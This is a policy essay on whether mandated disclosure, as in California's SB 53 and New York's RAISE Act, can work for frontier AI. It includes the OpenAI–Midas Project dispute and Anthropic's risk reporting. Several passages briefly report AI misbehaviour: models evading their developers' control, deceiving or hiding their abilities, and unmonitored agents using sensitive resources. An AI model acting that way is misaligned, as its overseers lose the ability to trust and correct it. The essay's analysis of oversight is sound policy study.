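# Frontier AI transparency laws and the failure of mandated disclosure

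## Why do Ben-Shahar and Schneider say mandated disclosure fails, and what do their critics answer?

Under mandated disclosure, the law requires a party to give others information instead of regulating what that party may do. American lenders must state their interest rates and fees, doctors must describe the alternatives to an operation, and colleges must publish their crime statistics. Lawyers call whoever must give the information the discloser and whoever is meant to use it the disclosee. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, two recent laws on the most powerful AI models, rely mainly on mandated disclosure, so an older debate about whether it works applies to them too.

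The case against mandated disclosure comes mainly from two law professors, Omri Ben-Shahar of the University of Chicago and Carl Schneider of the University of Michigan. They circulated *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* as a working paper in 2010, published it in the University of Pennsylvania Law Review in 2011, and followed it with a book, *More Than You Wanted to Know*, in 2014. For the article, they searched the statutes of California, Michigan and Illinois and found several hundred mandates, on subjects including mortgages, caskets and dog breeders. They collected other people's studies from many fields, without running experiments of their own, and concluded that mandated disclosure regularly fails and that the failure is inherent in the technique.

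### Three links that must all hold

Ben-Shahar and Schneider argue that mandated disclosure fails because it works only if three parties all do their part. Lawmakers must ask for the right information, disclosers must supply it clearly and in good faith, and disclosees must notice it, understand it and use it. Hypothetically, if each party did its part 70% of the time, independently of the others, disclosure would work about a third of the time.

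To mandate disclosure well, lawmakers have to identify a problem that needs regulating, decide that disclosure is the remedy, choose the information and state clearly what they require. Ben-Shahar and Schneider think political incentives distort this process from the start. Legislatures respond to what the two call "trouble stories", single misfortunes that may not reflect a wider problem. Disclosure is the easy response because it costs the treasury almost nothing and leaves prices and products alone. The US Senate passed the Truth in Lending Act of 1968, which governs what lenders tell borrowers, by 92 votes to none. Regulated firms often go along because the alternative may be worse for them. *Encasing Markets* (Chung 2024) describes financial firms embracing disclosure to avoid a fiduciary standard, which would have governed their conduct when they recommended investments. Mandates also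 grow, because legislatures add items after new misfortunes and hardly anything prompts them to remove one.

Even if lawmakers choose well, the discloser must still work out what the rule demands, collect the facts and explain them clearly, and even a willing discloser may fail. A doctor has to tell patients whatever a reasonable person would find significant, and aspirin alone has more than twenty listed side effects. Ben-Shahar and Schneider cite a 1999 study in which Braddock and colleagues examined conversations between doctors and patients for seven elements, including the alternatives, the risks, the uncertainties and the patient's preferences. Only 9 percent of the decisions met the criteria for a complete discussion. The figure measures what the doctors covered, not how much the patients understood or whether fuller conversations would have changed their choices.

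Reluctant disclosers have even more freedom to comply without informing. When health plans had to reveal how they paid their doctors, almost none mentioned that the payments might bias doctors' judgment, and more often they described the scheme as a reward for better care. One unit of the University of Michigan's hospital used a single consent statement for all its procedures and gave it to patients just before the procedure. Such wording is boilerplate, standard language that satisfies a disclosure rule but tells the reader little. A whole organization can fail in the same way through symbolic compliance, adopting the documents and offices a law requires without changing the conduct the law is meant to change.

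Most of the evidence concerns the people who are meant to read the disclosures. In a 2009 study that Ben-Shahar and Schneider use, Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen found that about one person in a thousand looks through a website's terms when the site shows them before the agreement. The median reader among them spent 29 seconds on the terms, enough time to read fewer than 150 words of a text that averaged over 2,000.

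More effort by the discloser does not reliably make disclosure work. Another team wanted patients to understand how health plans paid doctors, so it mailed them the information, telephoned them, repeated the main points and quizzed them. Patients learned a good deal, but most still could not answer more than half of the questions correctly.

Ben-Shahar and Schneider give several reasons why mandated disclosure fails, and low literacy is only one. Many people do not want to make the decision at all. In one study, patients scored 80 out of 100 on wanting information and 33 on wanting to decide for themselves. Disclosures also compete with one another for the same attention, which Ben-Shahar and Schneider call the accumulation problem. *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure*, their short summary of the book in The Regulatory Review, gives the example of a mortgage form that the US Consumer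 Financial Protection Bureau carefully redesigned. The form did well in laboratory tests, but at a real closing it is one of at least 50 forms the borrower receives.

### What the critique covers

All of this evidence is about shoppers, patients, borrowers and criminal suspects. Ben-Shahar and Schneider accordingly define mandated disclosure as a rule that makes one party give another a standard set of information that the lawmaker thinks the recipient needs to choose wisely. The recipient is typically a novice who faces an unfamiliar and complicated choice and is dealing with a specialist. They keep their claim fairly modest, writing that "we don't take the position that no disclosure can ever work." They blame the habit of informing unsophisticated people about too many problems and then expecting thoughtful decisions from them. They also accept that very simple information can help, such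 as the hygiene grades in Los Angeles restaurant windows.

Ben-Shahar goes further in a later post for corporate-governance readers, which shares its title with the book *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014). He lists the Securities Act of 1933 and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 among the mandates that scandals and crises have produced, and says that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed." Much of what companies file under those acts goes to professional investors, analysts and regulators. His words therefore give some support for applying the critique beyond consumer protection, but the studies behind it do not extend that far.

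One part of the 2010 paper even suggests that disclosure may work better for some readers. Ben-Shahar and Schneider write that experts learn patterns from past cases, which help them pick the important fact out of a mass of detail. Novices lack these patterns, and a form cannot supply them. If that is why consumers fail with complex disclosures, experienced readers should fail less often.

An intermediary is an expert, journalist, rating body or official who reads disclosures on other people's behalf and acts on them or passes on what matters. Ben-Shahar and Schneider doubt that intermediaries make mandated disclosure work. They argue that consumer watchdogs can and do get their information without a mandate, and that much of what the watchdogs publish comes from product tests and customer feedback. They also doubt that ordinary people find the watchdogs' reports any easier to use than the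 disclosures themselves. Ben-Shahar later went further, calling intermediaries largely substitutes for mandated disclosure.

Ben-Shahar and Schneider's argument that reviews and ratings can substitute for mandated disclosure seems right for toasters and hotels, which anyone can buy or visit and then review. It is much less convincing where only the discloser has the facts. A rating body can't find out what pollutants a factory released last year by ordering its products, and without a legal duty the factory may prefer to keep quiet. The argument assumes that intermediaries can get the information some other way, but in such cases they depend on the mandate.

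### The replies

Ryan Bubb, a law professor at New York University, accepts most of the critique. In *TMI?*, Bubb (2015) restates it using a distinction from psychology between quick, automatic judgment and slow, deliberate thought. Most mandates rely on deliberate thought, which people seldom use, and he finds Ben-Shahar and Schneider convincing about those mandates. But some disclosures work without it. Graphic pictures on cigarette packs influence smokers through fear and disgust, and calorie counts on Starbucks menus cut the average calories per purchase by 6 percent, although a survey found no significant improvement in what customers knew about calories.

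Bubb is also skeptical of this second kind. Using survey data on smokers, he calculates that only 41.5 percent underestimate the risk of dying from smoking. The other 58.5 percent estimate it correctly or overestimate it, so a picture that makes everyone more afraid would make their estimates less accurate. He regards such labels as attempts to steer behavior, which governments should justify as they would any other coercive rule.

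Bubb's main objection is to the remedy. The book proposes a presumption against mandated disclosure, and Bubb thinks any presumption cuts off inquiry too early. He would test each mandate against the alternatives, and he expects that many would have to be repealed. The two sides also interpret the same evidence differently, as with a study of salad dressing. Before the United States required nutrition labels, makers of low-fat dressings usually printed the fat content and makers of fatty ones did not. After the requirement took effect, sales of the fattiest dressings fell. To Bubb, this shows that sellers leave out useful facts when disclosure is voluntary, and that buyers do not assume the worst when a fact is missing. Ben-Shahar and Schneider reply that tastes were already changing and that the labels may have had little to do with it. The sales figures alone are not enough to show who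 is right.

In *Defending Disclosure*, published in The Regulatory Review, Eric Orts of the Wharton School argues more broadly that Ben-Shahar and Schneider overreach. He separates disclosures that governments require from the long terms of service that companies write to protect themselves from lawsuits. The book reproduces Apple's iTunes terms as an example, and Orts objects that private lawyers wrote much of that text. His objection has some merit, since the one-in-a-thousand figure comes from the same kind of document. He also lists mandates that he thinks work: certified company accounts, greenhouse gas reports, the financial reports that very large banks send to the Federal Reserve, and even tax returns.

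Orts gives no measured results for these examples, and he says only that company accounts probably reduce fraud. Though he does not dwell on it, the disclosures he lists go to readers who, unlike a borrower at a closing table, don't need the discloser's goodwill to act on what they learn. A tax agency can audit and fine the person who filed a return, and the Federal Reserve supervises the banks that report to it.

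*Disclosure as Distribution*, a law journal article, answers differently, noting that some people favor disclosure because it respects the recipient's autonomy, whatever the recipient then does with it. By that standard, a form that nobody reads still succeeds, so Ben-Shahar and Schneider disagree with disclosure's defenders about values but have not shown that it fails. This argument may help defend informed consent, but it offers little support for a law meant to prevent accidents.

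### When the main reader is not a consumer

Defenders of disclosure often cite pollution reporting. The first counter-example in another essay in the same series, *Are Mandated Environmental, Health and Safety Risk Disclosures Really as Bad as iTunes License Agreements?*, is the Toxics Release Inventory, a public record of the toxic chemicals that American industry handles and releases. Congress created it in 1986, two years after a gas leak at a factory in Bhopal, India, killed people living nearby. The statute required plants to report their emissions but did not limit them. According to *Rethinking Environmental Disclosure*, pollution nonetheless "seemed to decrease", and many lawyers came to see information as a third wave of environmental law.

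Readers of the Toxics Release Inventory included people with some leverage over the companies. *Pollution as News*, James Hamilton's 1995 paper, examines how the media and the stock market reacted to it. But the inventory may not have caused the apparent fall in emissions. Plants supply their own figures, so a drop in the totals could reflect cleaner production or a new way of estimating, and other pressures on the same plants could have lowered emissions anyway. Ben-Shahar and Schneider raise the same objection about salad dressing.

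The evidence for restaurant grades is stronger, though diners are their main readers. Jin and Leslie (2003) found that foodborne illness fell 20 percent in Los Angeles after restaurants began to post letter grades from the public health inspector. Ho (2012) looked at similar schemes in San Diego and New York and found no health benefit. In San Diego nearly every restaurant had an A, so the grades did little to help diners choose. In New York a restaurant's score one year had little to do with its score at later inspections. Bubb, who discusses both studies, attributes the difference to poor inspection systems in San Diego and New York, while Ben-Shahar and Schneider treat it as a sign that simple scores are hard to keep accurate. Evidence from three cities with different inspectorates is not enough to show which explanation is right.

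Campus crime reports show this drift in more detail. The Clery Act, a federal law prompted by the murder of a student in her dormitory, makes about 6,600 colleges publish three years of crime statistics along with their security policies. Ben-Shahar and Schneider rely on a 2009 news report about the law, so their evidence is people's accounts rather than measurements. An expert who audits colleges reported never having found one fully in compliance. The rules count aggravated assaults by victim but robberies by incident. Colleges publish totals without rates, which makes a campus that encourages students to report crimes look more dangerous than one that does not. One official who visited dormitories on the day the printed reports arrived found trash cans full of them. Critics also call company filings too long and too wordy to help anyone decide on an investment, even though those filings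 have professional readers.

Hospital report cards went wrong in another way, by changing what doctors did. In one survey, fewer than 1 percent of patients knew the rating of their hospital or surgeon. But Dranove and colleagues (2003) found that the ratings made providers reluctant to take severely ill patients, who might lower their scores, and that costs rose and outcomes worsened, especially for the sickest.

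To answer the critique, defenders of any disclosure law therefore need to show who will read the disclosure and what those readers can do with it. Showing that experts read it or that companies respond to it is not enough, because the experts may lack the power to act and the companies may improve only the figures they report.

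## What do the AI laws require companies to disclose, and to whom?

Before SB 53 and the RAISE Act, California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have required companies to hire outside auditors and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, though smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it imposed strict standards on even the basic uses of large models.

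### The case for transparency first

Two people who had disagreed about SB 1047 soon proposed something both could support. Dean Ball was then a policy analyst at the Mercatus Center and has since joined OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project. In TIME's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024), they suggested four measures, which companies could adopt voluntarily or governments could require:

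- A company would tell the public when it first saw a major new capability in a model, without explaining how it got there. A federal institute could publish the news and keep the company anonymous.
- Companies would publish the goals and principles they train their models to follow, so that users could tell intended behavior from unintended.
- Companies would publish their safety cases, meaning their arguments for why a model will not cause a catastrophe. They could redact sensitive parts, and no regulator would have to approve them.
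- The law would protect employees who report lawbreaking or extreme risks, starting from the protections in SB 1047.

Ball and Kokotajlo agreed on these measures because neither was confident about how capable AI would become, and both thought the best evidence was inside a few companies that rarely published their research. They argued that without this evidence, the public might pass harmful laws or fail to act when it should. The argument applies whether one mainly fears bad regulation or the technology itself. They also thought transparency had fewer downsides than other rules. However, their plan depends on outside readers. Scientists could criticize a safety case, but reading it would not give anyone the power to stop a release.

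After his veto, Newsom asked three scholars to lead a study of the subject. The resulting paper, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), endorsed no particular bill but recommended an approach it called "trust but verify." Under this approach, the state would start with what developers disclose, because they know their own models best, and other people would then be able to check those disclosures.

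The reason to check what companies say comes from the history of other industries. Tobacco companies hid what they knew about smoking and cancer. ExxonMobil's researchers forecast global warming with 63 to 83 percent accuracy while the company publicly called such forecasts speculative. Bommasani and colleagues argue that outside risk assessment could have given policymakers the evidence earlier. These cases are good evidence that companies may conceal risks, but they don't show that a disclosure law would have changed the companies' behavior.

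The California Report generally favors disclosure to the public, because citizens, journalists, academics and civil society groups are often the first to notice harm. In some cases it favors disclosure only to a government agency or a certified auditor. Like critics of mandated disclosure, it acknowledges that transparency "is often insufficient" by itself and that developers cannot disclose risks they have not discovered. It therefore recommends evaluation by independent third parties and legal protection for researchers who test models, since some companies' terms of service threaten them with bans. To avoid "transparency washing," a pursuit of openness that changes nothing, it calls for clear standards and a plan for using what companies disclose.

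### How the California bill shrank

Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, wrote SB 53 to put the California Report's recommendations into law. Earlier versions of the bill required more verification than the final law. According to the digests collected in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), large developers would have had to hire an independent auditor every year from 2030. The auditor would have judged whether the company had followed its own safety protocol and sent a summary to the state's Attorney General.

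Amendments in early September 2025 removed that requirement. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), an analysis written for legislators, lists other changes meant to answer the bill's opponents. These changes cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold for the heavier duties from $100 million to $500 million. They also made confidential the assessments of risks from a company's internal use of its models, which the bill would have made public.

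Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, supported SB 53. It told legislators that the bill would formalize what it and other leading companies already did, and that without a law, competition might tempt companies to disclose less. It also preferred disclosure to the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. This preference fits Ben-Shahar and Schneider's view that regulated firms accept disclosure to avoid something worse. But Anthropic's point about competition does support a mandate, because a company that discloses voluntarily can lose out to a rival that doesn't. Several business groups wanted further changes. They complained that a company might have to pay $1 million for a paperwork error and that hackers might steal the confidential summaries.

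The Senate gave SB 53 final approval by 29 votes to 8 (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025). Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

### What SB 53 requires

The final text, the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), applies to frontier developers, which are companies or people that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

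Nearly all the disclosures concern catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. The law does not cover biased hiring software, for example.

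A large frontier developer must publish a **frontier AI framework**, a document explaining how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. The statute lists ten subjects the framework must cover, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous, the safeguards the company then applies, its use of outside evaluators, and its protection of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The company must describe how it "approaches" each subject, but it can choose the approach. It could set a high threshold for danger or make little use of outside evaluators and still comply, as long as it said so. It must review the framework every year, and if it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

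SB 53 also requires the company to follow the framework it has published. This is the only place where the law regulates how a company manages risk as well as what it discloses, since breaking a safety commitment violates the law. But the company writes its own commitments, and a vague one is harder to break than a precise one. The company can also withdraw a commitment if it publishes a reason. The duty may therefore encourage boilerplate, even though it is meant to make frameworks matter.

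Every frontier developer must publish a **transparency report** when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. A smaller developer must state only basic facts, such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and a way to contact the company. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, and describe the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. It may include all of this in a system card, a technical document that many companies already publish with a new model.

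A company may redact both the framework and the transparency report where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must explain the redactions as far as it can and keep the unredacted versions for five years. The statute does not expressly give any official the right to read them.

**Internal use.** A company may use a powerful model for months before releasing it, and a model it never offers to outsiders needs no transparency report. Large frontier developers must therefore send California's Office of Emergency Services (OES) summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. OES must restrict access to the summaries, which are exempt from the state's public records law. The statute requires OES to review incident reports and allows it to share them with other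 officials, but it has no such provisions for these summaries.

**Incidents.** All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident to OES within 15 days of discovering it. The statute defines four kinds of event that qualify. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report to OES need only include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain" description and whether the incident involved internal use. Members of the public may also file reports, but OES need not review them. From 2027, OES must give the legislature and the governor an annual summary that names no companies.

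**False statements and penalties.** No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk. Large frontier developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. A company has a defense if it spoke in good faith and its statement was reasonable at the time. Only the Attorney General can sue. The penalty depends on the severity of the violation and is capped at $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2 percent of a large frontier developer's annual revenue. Only large frontier developers can be fined this way, so a smaller one that hides an incident breaks the law but doesn't face this penalty.

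SB 53 sets no safety standard that models must meet and requires no outside audit. The legislature acknowledged the limits of this approach in the statute, writing that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care." The law also requires less than Ball and Kokotajlo proposed. It does not make companies publish their models' training goals, it requires summaries instead of full safety cases, and it gives the public no information about unreleased capabilities.

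### Whistleblowers

Employees could make up for some of the missing verification, because they can compare what a company publishes with what it does. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from punishing or silencing a "covered employee" who reports a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The list of permitted recipients includes the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate, but not journalists.

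Large frontier developers must also run an internal channel where employees can report concerns anonymously, send monthly updates to each employee who uses it, and share the reports with directors and officers every quarter. If an employee sues for retaliation and shows that their report contributed to the company's action against them, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway.

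The main criticism is that these rules protect too few people. They cover only employees whose jobs include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who finds a problem while doing other work may not qualify, although California's general whistleblower law still protects employees who report violations of SB 53. The September amendments also removed contractors. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection pointed out that this excludes auditors and red-teamers, the specialists who attack a model to find its weaknesses. They may be the only outsiders who examine a model closely before its release. Bommasani and colleagues had noted that covering contractors would strengthen accountability but also cost companies more, since they might need new reporting channels.

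Many whistleblower laws protect only reports of illegal acts, and the California Report warned that a company could ignore its own safety policy without breaking any law. SB 53 mostly closes that gap for large frontier developers by requiring them to follow their frameworks and by also protecting reports of serious danger. Business groups replied that existing law was enough and that people could reasonably disagree about what counts as a "specific and substantial danger."

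### How New York's law changed

New York's legislature passed a tougher law, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. That version prohibited large developers from releasing a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm." Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* reports that the Act defined this as death or serious injury to 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damage, through certain weapons or through criminal conduct by a model acting on its own. The ban would have restricted companies' conduct regardless of what they disclosed.

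Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025, but only after agreeing with legislators to rewrite it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity." Her objection was partly fair, because a developer could not easily have known in advance which risks a court would find unreasonable. Yet the amendment she signed on 27 March 2026 removed the limit on releases instead of making it more specific. It replaced the 2025 text with one modeled on SB 53, using the same thresholds and definition of catastrophic risk.

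The amendment also weakened enforcement. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million instead of $10 million, and for a later one $3 million instead of $30 million. The amended text, on the New York State Senate's website, confirms the new figures. The original act would have let the state's Attorney General read companies' safety protocols without redactions, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The final text has no such provision and no whistleblower protections.

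In other ways the RAISE Act goes further than SB 53. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. Large frontier developers must describe "in detail" how they handle each subject in their frameworks, a phrase SB 53 lacks. They also need the state's agreement to send their internal-use summaries less often than every three months.

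The largest addition is a new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers. Large frontier developers pay for the office and must file a statement with it naming their owners and contacts. The office can fine a company $1,000 a day for not filing, but the act gives it no power to reject a filing because a model is dangerous.

The office can also make rules, including ones that require companies to report or publish more. California's OES can only make rules that accept federal incident-reporting requirements in place of the state's own. Ben-Shahar and Schneider argue that lawmakers often ask for the wrong information. A specialized office could correct this without waiting for a new statute, but it could also keep asking for more, which Ben-Shahar and Schneider think usually happens with disclosure laws.

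The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it has no enforcement record. Both states' laws may face a federal challenge. Davis Wright Tremaine reports that an executive order by President Trump directs federal agencies to contest state AI laws they consider too burdensome.

### Who can act on the information

The table sets out each duty to give information under SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act.

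| Duty | Who receives the information | Does the public see it? | What the recipient can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | Anyone, on the company's website | Yes, with redactions | Readers can criticize it and compare companies; the Attorney General can sue if a company does not publish or follow it |
| Transparency report | Anyone, on the company's website | Yes, with redactions | Readers can compare it with the framework; the Attorney General can sue a large developer over a missing or misleading report |
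| Summary of risk from internal use | OES in California; the new office in New York | No | California's statute names no next step; New York's office may share it with other agencies |
| Critical safety incident report | OES within 15 days; New York's office within 72 hours | No, and the yearly summaries for state leaders are anonymous | Both must review it and may pass it to other officials |
| Warning of imminent danger | Police or another suitable authority, within 24 hours | Neither law requires it | The authority can use the powers it already has |
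| Whistleblower report (California only) | The Attorney General, a federal authority, or certain people in the company | No, and the yearly summary for state leaders is anonymous | The Attorney General can sue over violations or alert other officials |
| Ownership and contact statement (New York only) | New York's office | The office publishes a list of the companies that have filed | The office can fine a company for not filing or for false information |

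Consumers are not the main audience for any of these documents, so the evidence about unread contracts and mortgage forms does not apply directly. But the recipients can do less with the information than a tax agency or a bank supervisor could. Researchers and journalists get the published documents and can only apply public pressure. OES gets the confidential ones, but SB 53 does not authorize it to inspect a company's records or order changes. The Attorney General can sue but does not receive the incident reports directly, because the September amendments to the bill sent them to OES instead.

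Regular audits would give the Attorney General independent evidence of whether a company follows its framework. In June 2025, Bommasani and colleagues reported that legislators in Illinois and New York were considering bills that combined published safety protocols with annual third-party audits. New York's final law doesn't require audits, so officials in both states depend on the companies' own accounts unless an employee or outside researcher contradicts them.

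## Can expert readers make use of what the companies publish?

Ben-Shahar and Schneider describe a borrower who receives at least 50 forms at a single closing. The safety frameworks of twelve AI companies total little more than 100 pages, and most people with a reason to read them are specialists. This is the main reason to think that SB 53 and the RAISE Act might escape Ben-Shahar and Schneider's critique of mandated disclosure. Specialists can compare one company's framework with another's, or this year's version with last year's. When they find a problem, journalists can report it to people who will never read the frameworks. And because SB 53 requires large frontier developers to follow their frameworks, the Attorney General may have grounds to sue a developer that breaks its promises.

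Some of these specialists work for rival companies. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) describes researchers who study other companies' system cards and risk reports to learn how those companies train and monitor their models. Rivals learn about each other's work mainly from these publications, because it is hard for legal and social reasons to share such details privately. Unlike a borrower, these researchers understand what they read and may be able to change what their own company does.

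The counter-argument is that expertise doesn't help much when a document contains nothing definite. No reader can tell whether a company has kept a promise to act "as appropriate," or check a test result that the company has blacked out. The duty to follow a framework may also encourage companies to write vague ones. Cotra, who works at METR, which evaluates AI models and their risks, partly agrees. She thinks companies' current claims about losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove, and that the documents rivals study often lack the detail needed to copy a method.

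### What twelve frameworks promise

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at the organization SaferAI examined the frameworks of twelve companies that had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish them. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analyzing them, reducing them, and governing the whole process.

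For each criterion, a framework could earn 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 percent. A score of 0 meant the company did not mention the subject, 50 meant it addressed the subject moderately but left important gaps, and 100 meant its approach was exemplary. A framework earned less for saying "we may consider" than for saying "we will." One researcher scored the first three areas, another scored governance, and two more then reviewed everything. They published a quotation and their reasoning for each of the 780 scores, so anyone who disagrees with a score can see where they differ from the researchers.

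Anthropic scored highest, with 34 percent, followed by OpenAI with 33. Cohere came last with 8, and the median was 18. Stelling and colleagues deliberately chose a demanding benchmark from industries with decades of practice, so the scores look worse than they are. A comparison within the industry is fairer. A company that copied the best existing answer to each criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median.

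In the detailed results, all twelve companies scored below 25 percent on stating, in terms an outsider could check, how much risk they would accept. Nine scored zero on committing to look for kinds of risk nobody has yet identified. None committed to letting outside evaluators write their reports independently and publish them without suppression.

Comparing versions of the frameworks was more productive. Two companies revised theirs during the study, and Stelling and colleagues found that both had weakened some commitments without clearly explaining why. In February 2025, xAI committed to having outside testers try to defeat its safeguards. By August, it said only that it might show such testers unredacted versions of its publications. Google DeepMind had defined one danger threshold as AI that substantially accelerates AI research, for example to twice the pace of 2020–2024. The next version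 referred only to "historical rates," which makes it harder to tell when a model has reached the threshold.

An ordinary reader would probably have missed both changes. SB 53 should make such changes easier to spot, because a company that materially alters its framework must now publish a justification. The theory that enforcement makes companies promise less doesn't fully explain the two revisions, because both came before Newsom signed the law, when no California official could have sued a company for breaking its framework. The companies might have been preparing for regulation, but they evidently had other reasons to prefer looser wording.

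The study has limits that also apply to expert reading in general. Stelling and colleagues scored whether a commitment was present, so a company could set its danger threshold far too high and still score well. They could not see whether companies kept their promises. They mention that xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, a standard summary of a model's tests and limits, although its framework promised to share evaluation results. They also disclose that SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

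Experts using different criteria also rank the companies differently. Meta scored 21 percent in this study and Google DeepMind 20, while AI Lab Watch, a rating project that covered more than frameworks, gave Meta 5 percent and DeepMind 20. Someone who relies on ratings would still need to know what each one measures. Ben-Shahar and Schneider make a similar complaint that intermediaries' reports can be as hard to use as the disclosures themselves.

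### Anthropic's two frameworks

We can learn little from these scores about how companies write once the law binds them, because the study covers frameworks from before SB 53 took effect. The clearest comparison is Anthropic, which since 2023 has published a Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), its voluntary account of how it will manage dangerous capabilities. In December 2025 it added a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53. It was the first major technology company to release such a plan, according to *Anthropic's Plan to Comply With State AI Law* (Wu, 2025).

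Anthropic argued at the time that SB 53 would stop companies from quietly abandoning their transparency commitments, and in its announcement praised the law for "preserving flexibility in how developers implement their safety measures." Critics think the company has used this flexibility to promise less. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, calls the new framework a weaker alternative to the RSP and says it contains nothing binding about models the company uses internally. In the exchange that followed, reported in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended both the compliance framework and recent changes to the RSP as necessary for flexibility. Calvin's view gets some support from Stelling and colleagues, who had to choose one of the two documents to score and chose the RSP because it was more comprehensive.

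If only the compliance framework binds Anthropic, a promise that appears only in the RSP may not be enforceable in court, although the company still could not make materially misleading statements about it. A company could then keep its ambitious promises in a voluntary policy and its enforceable ones in a thinner document. One argument for this split is that a company that had to put every promise in the enforceable document might drop the experimental ones.

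In February 2026, a month after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a third version of the RSP that removed its commitments to pause regardless of what its competitors did. Fear of a lawsuit is a poor explanation for the change, despite the suggestive timing, if the RSP isn't the enforceable document. Stelling and colleagues note that Anthropic gave extensive reasons for the change, unlike xAI and Google DeepMind. Readers therefore knew what the company had given up and could judge its reasons, though they could not reverse the decision.

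METR (2025) released a sample framework into the public domain, which companies can use to write their own with less effort. It has example wording and blank sections, and is based mainly on the European Union's code of practice for AI developers. Shared wording makes frameworks easier to compare, but it also helps companies produce boilerplate. METR says the sample does not necessarily represent its idea of a good framework.

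### The Midas Project's complaint against OpenAI

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a small watchdog group, tried to hold OpenAI to its published promises. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reported the group's allegation in Fortune within about a week of the release of OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. It was the first model that OpenAI rated a "high" cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework. For models with that rating, the framework calls for special safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, for instance by acting deceptively or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

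OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with SB 53. In its view, the framework requires these safeguards only when a model combines high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the safety report published with the model. Its tests and internal experts had found no long-range autonomy. But OpenAI said it had no definitive way to measure this ability and relied on substitute tests while it developed better ones.

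The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global rankings for completing tasks autonomously. It also argued that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before releasing the model. Calvin, who read the same documents, did not find them ambiguous.

This case partly fits the expert-reader argument. A reader with no special access compared what a company had promised with what it reported doing, and a national magazine published the result. But the documents alone could not settle the dispute. A court could decide what the framework meant, but finding out whether the model had long-range autonomy would take better tests or access to the model. California's Attorney General could seek answers to both questions, but the office would not tell Nolan whether it was investigating. The allegation therefore doesn't establish that OpenAI broke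 the law.

Either OpenAI's interpretation is right and its unclear drafting implied a promise it had never made, or the company reinterpreted a safeguard when it became inconvenient. A precise framework would have given OpenAI less room to argue. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that SB 53 requires companies to do little more than adopt a safety plan of their choice and be honest about whether they follow it.

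### What METR found with private access

Most outsiders see only what a company publishes. METR has seen more, and its reviews of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) show how much difference this makes. Anthropic issued the report in August to argue that catastrophic risk from its models was low. SB 53 did not require it, because the law does not call for regular public reports covering unreleased models. Anthropic issues its risk reports under the RSP and can change the rules for them. The August edition lists changes made since the previous one, including changes to redaction and outside review.

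Anthropic used this freedom to reveal some unflattering facts. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* discusses several, including a case in which unmonitored AI agents had access to sensitive resources and another in which the company trained a model directly on misaligned behavior during a production run. A company that did only what SB 53 requires might never have published them.

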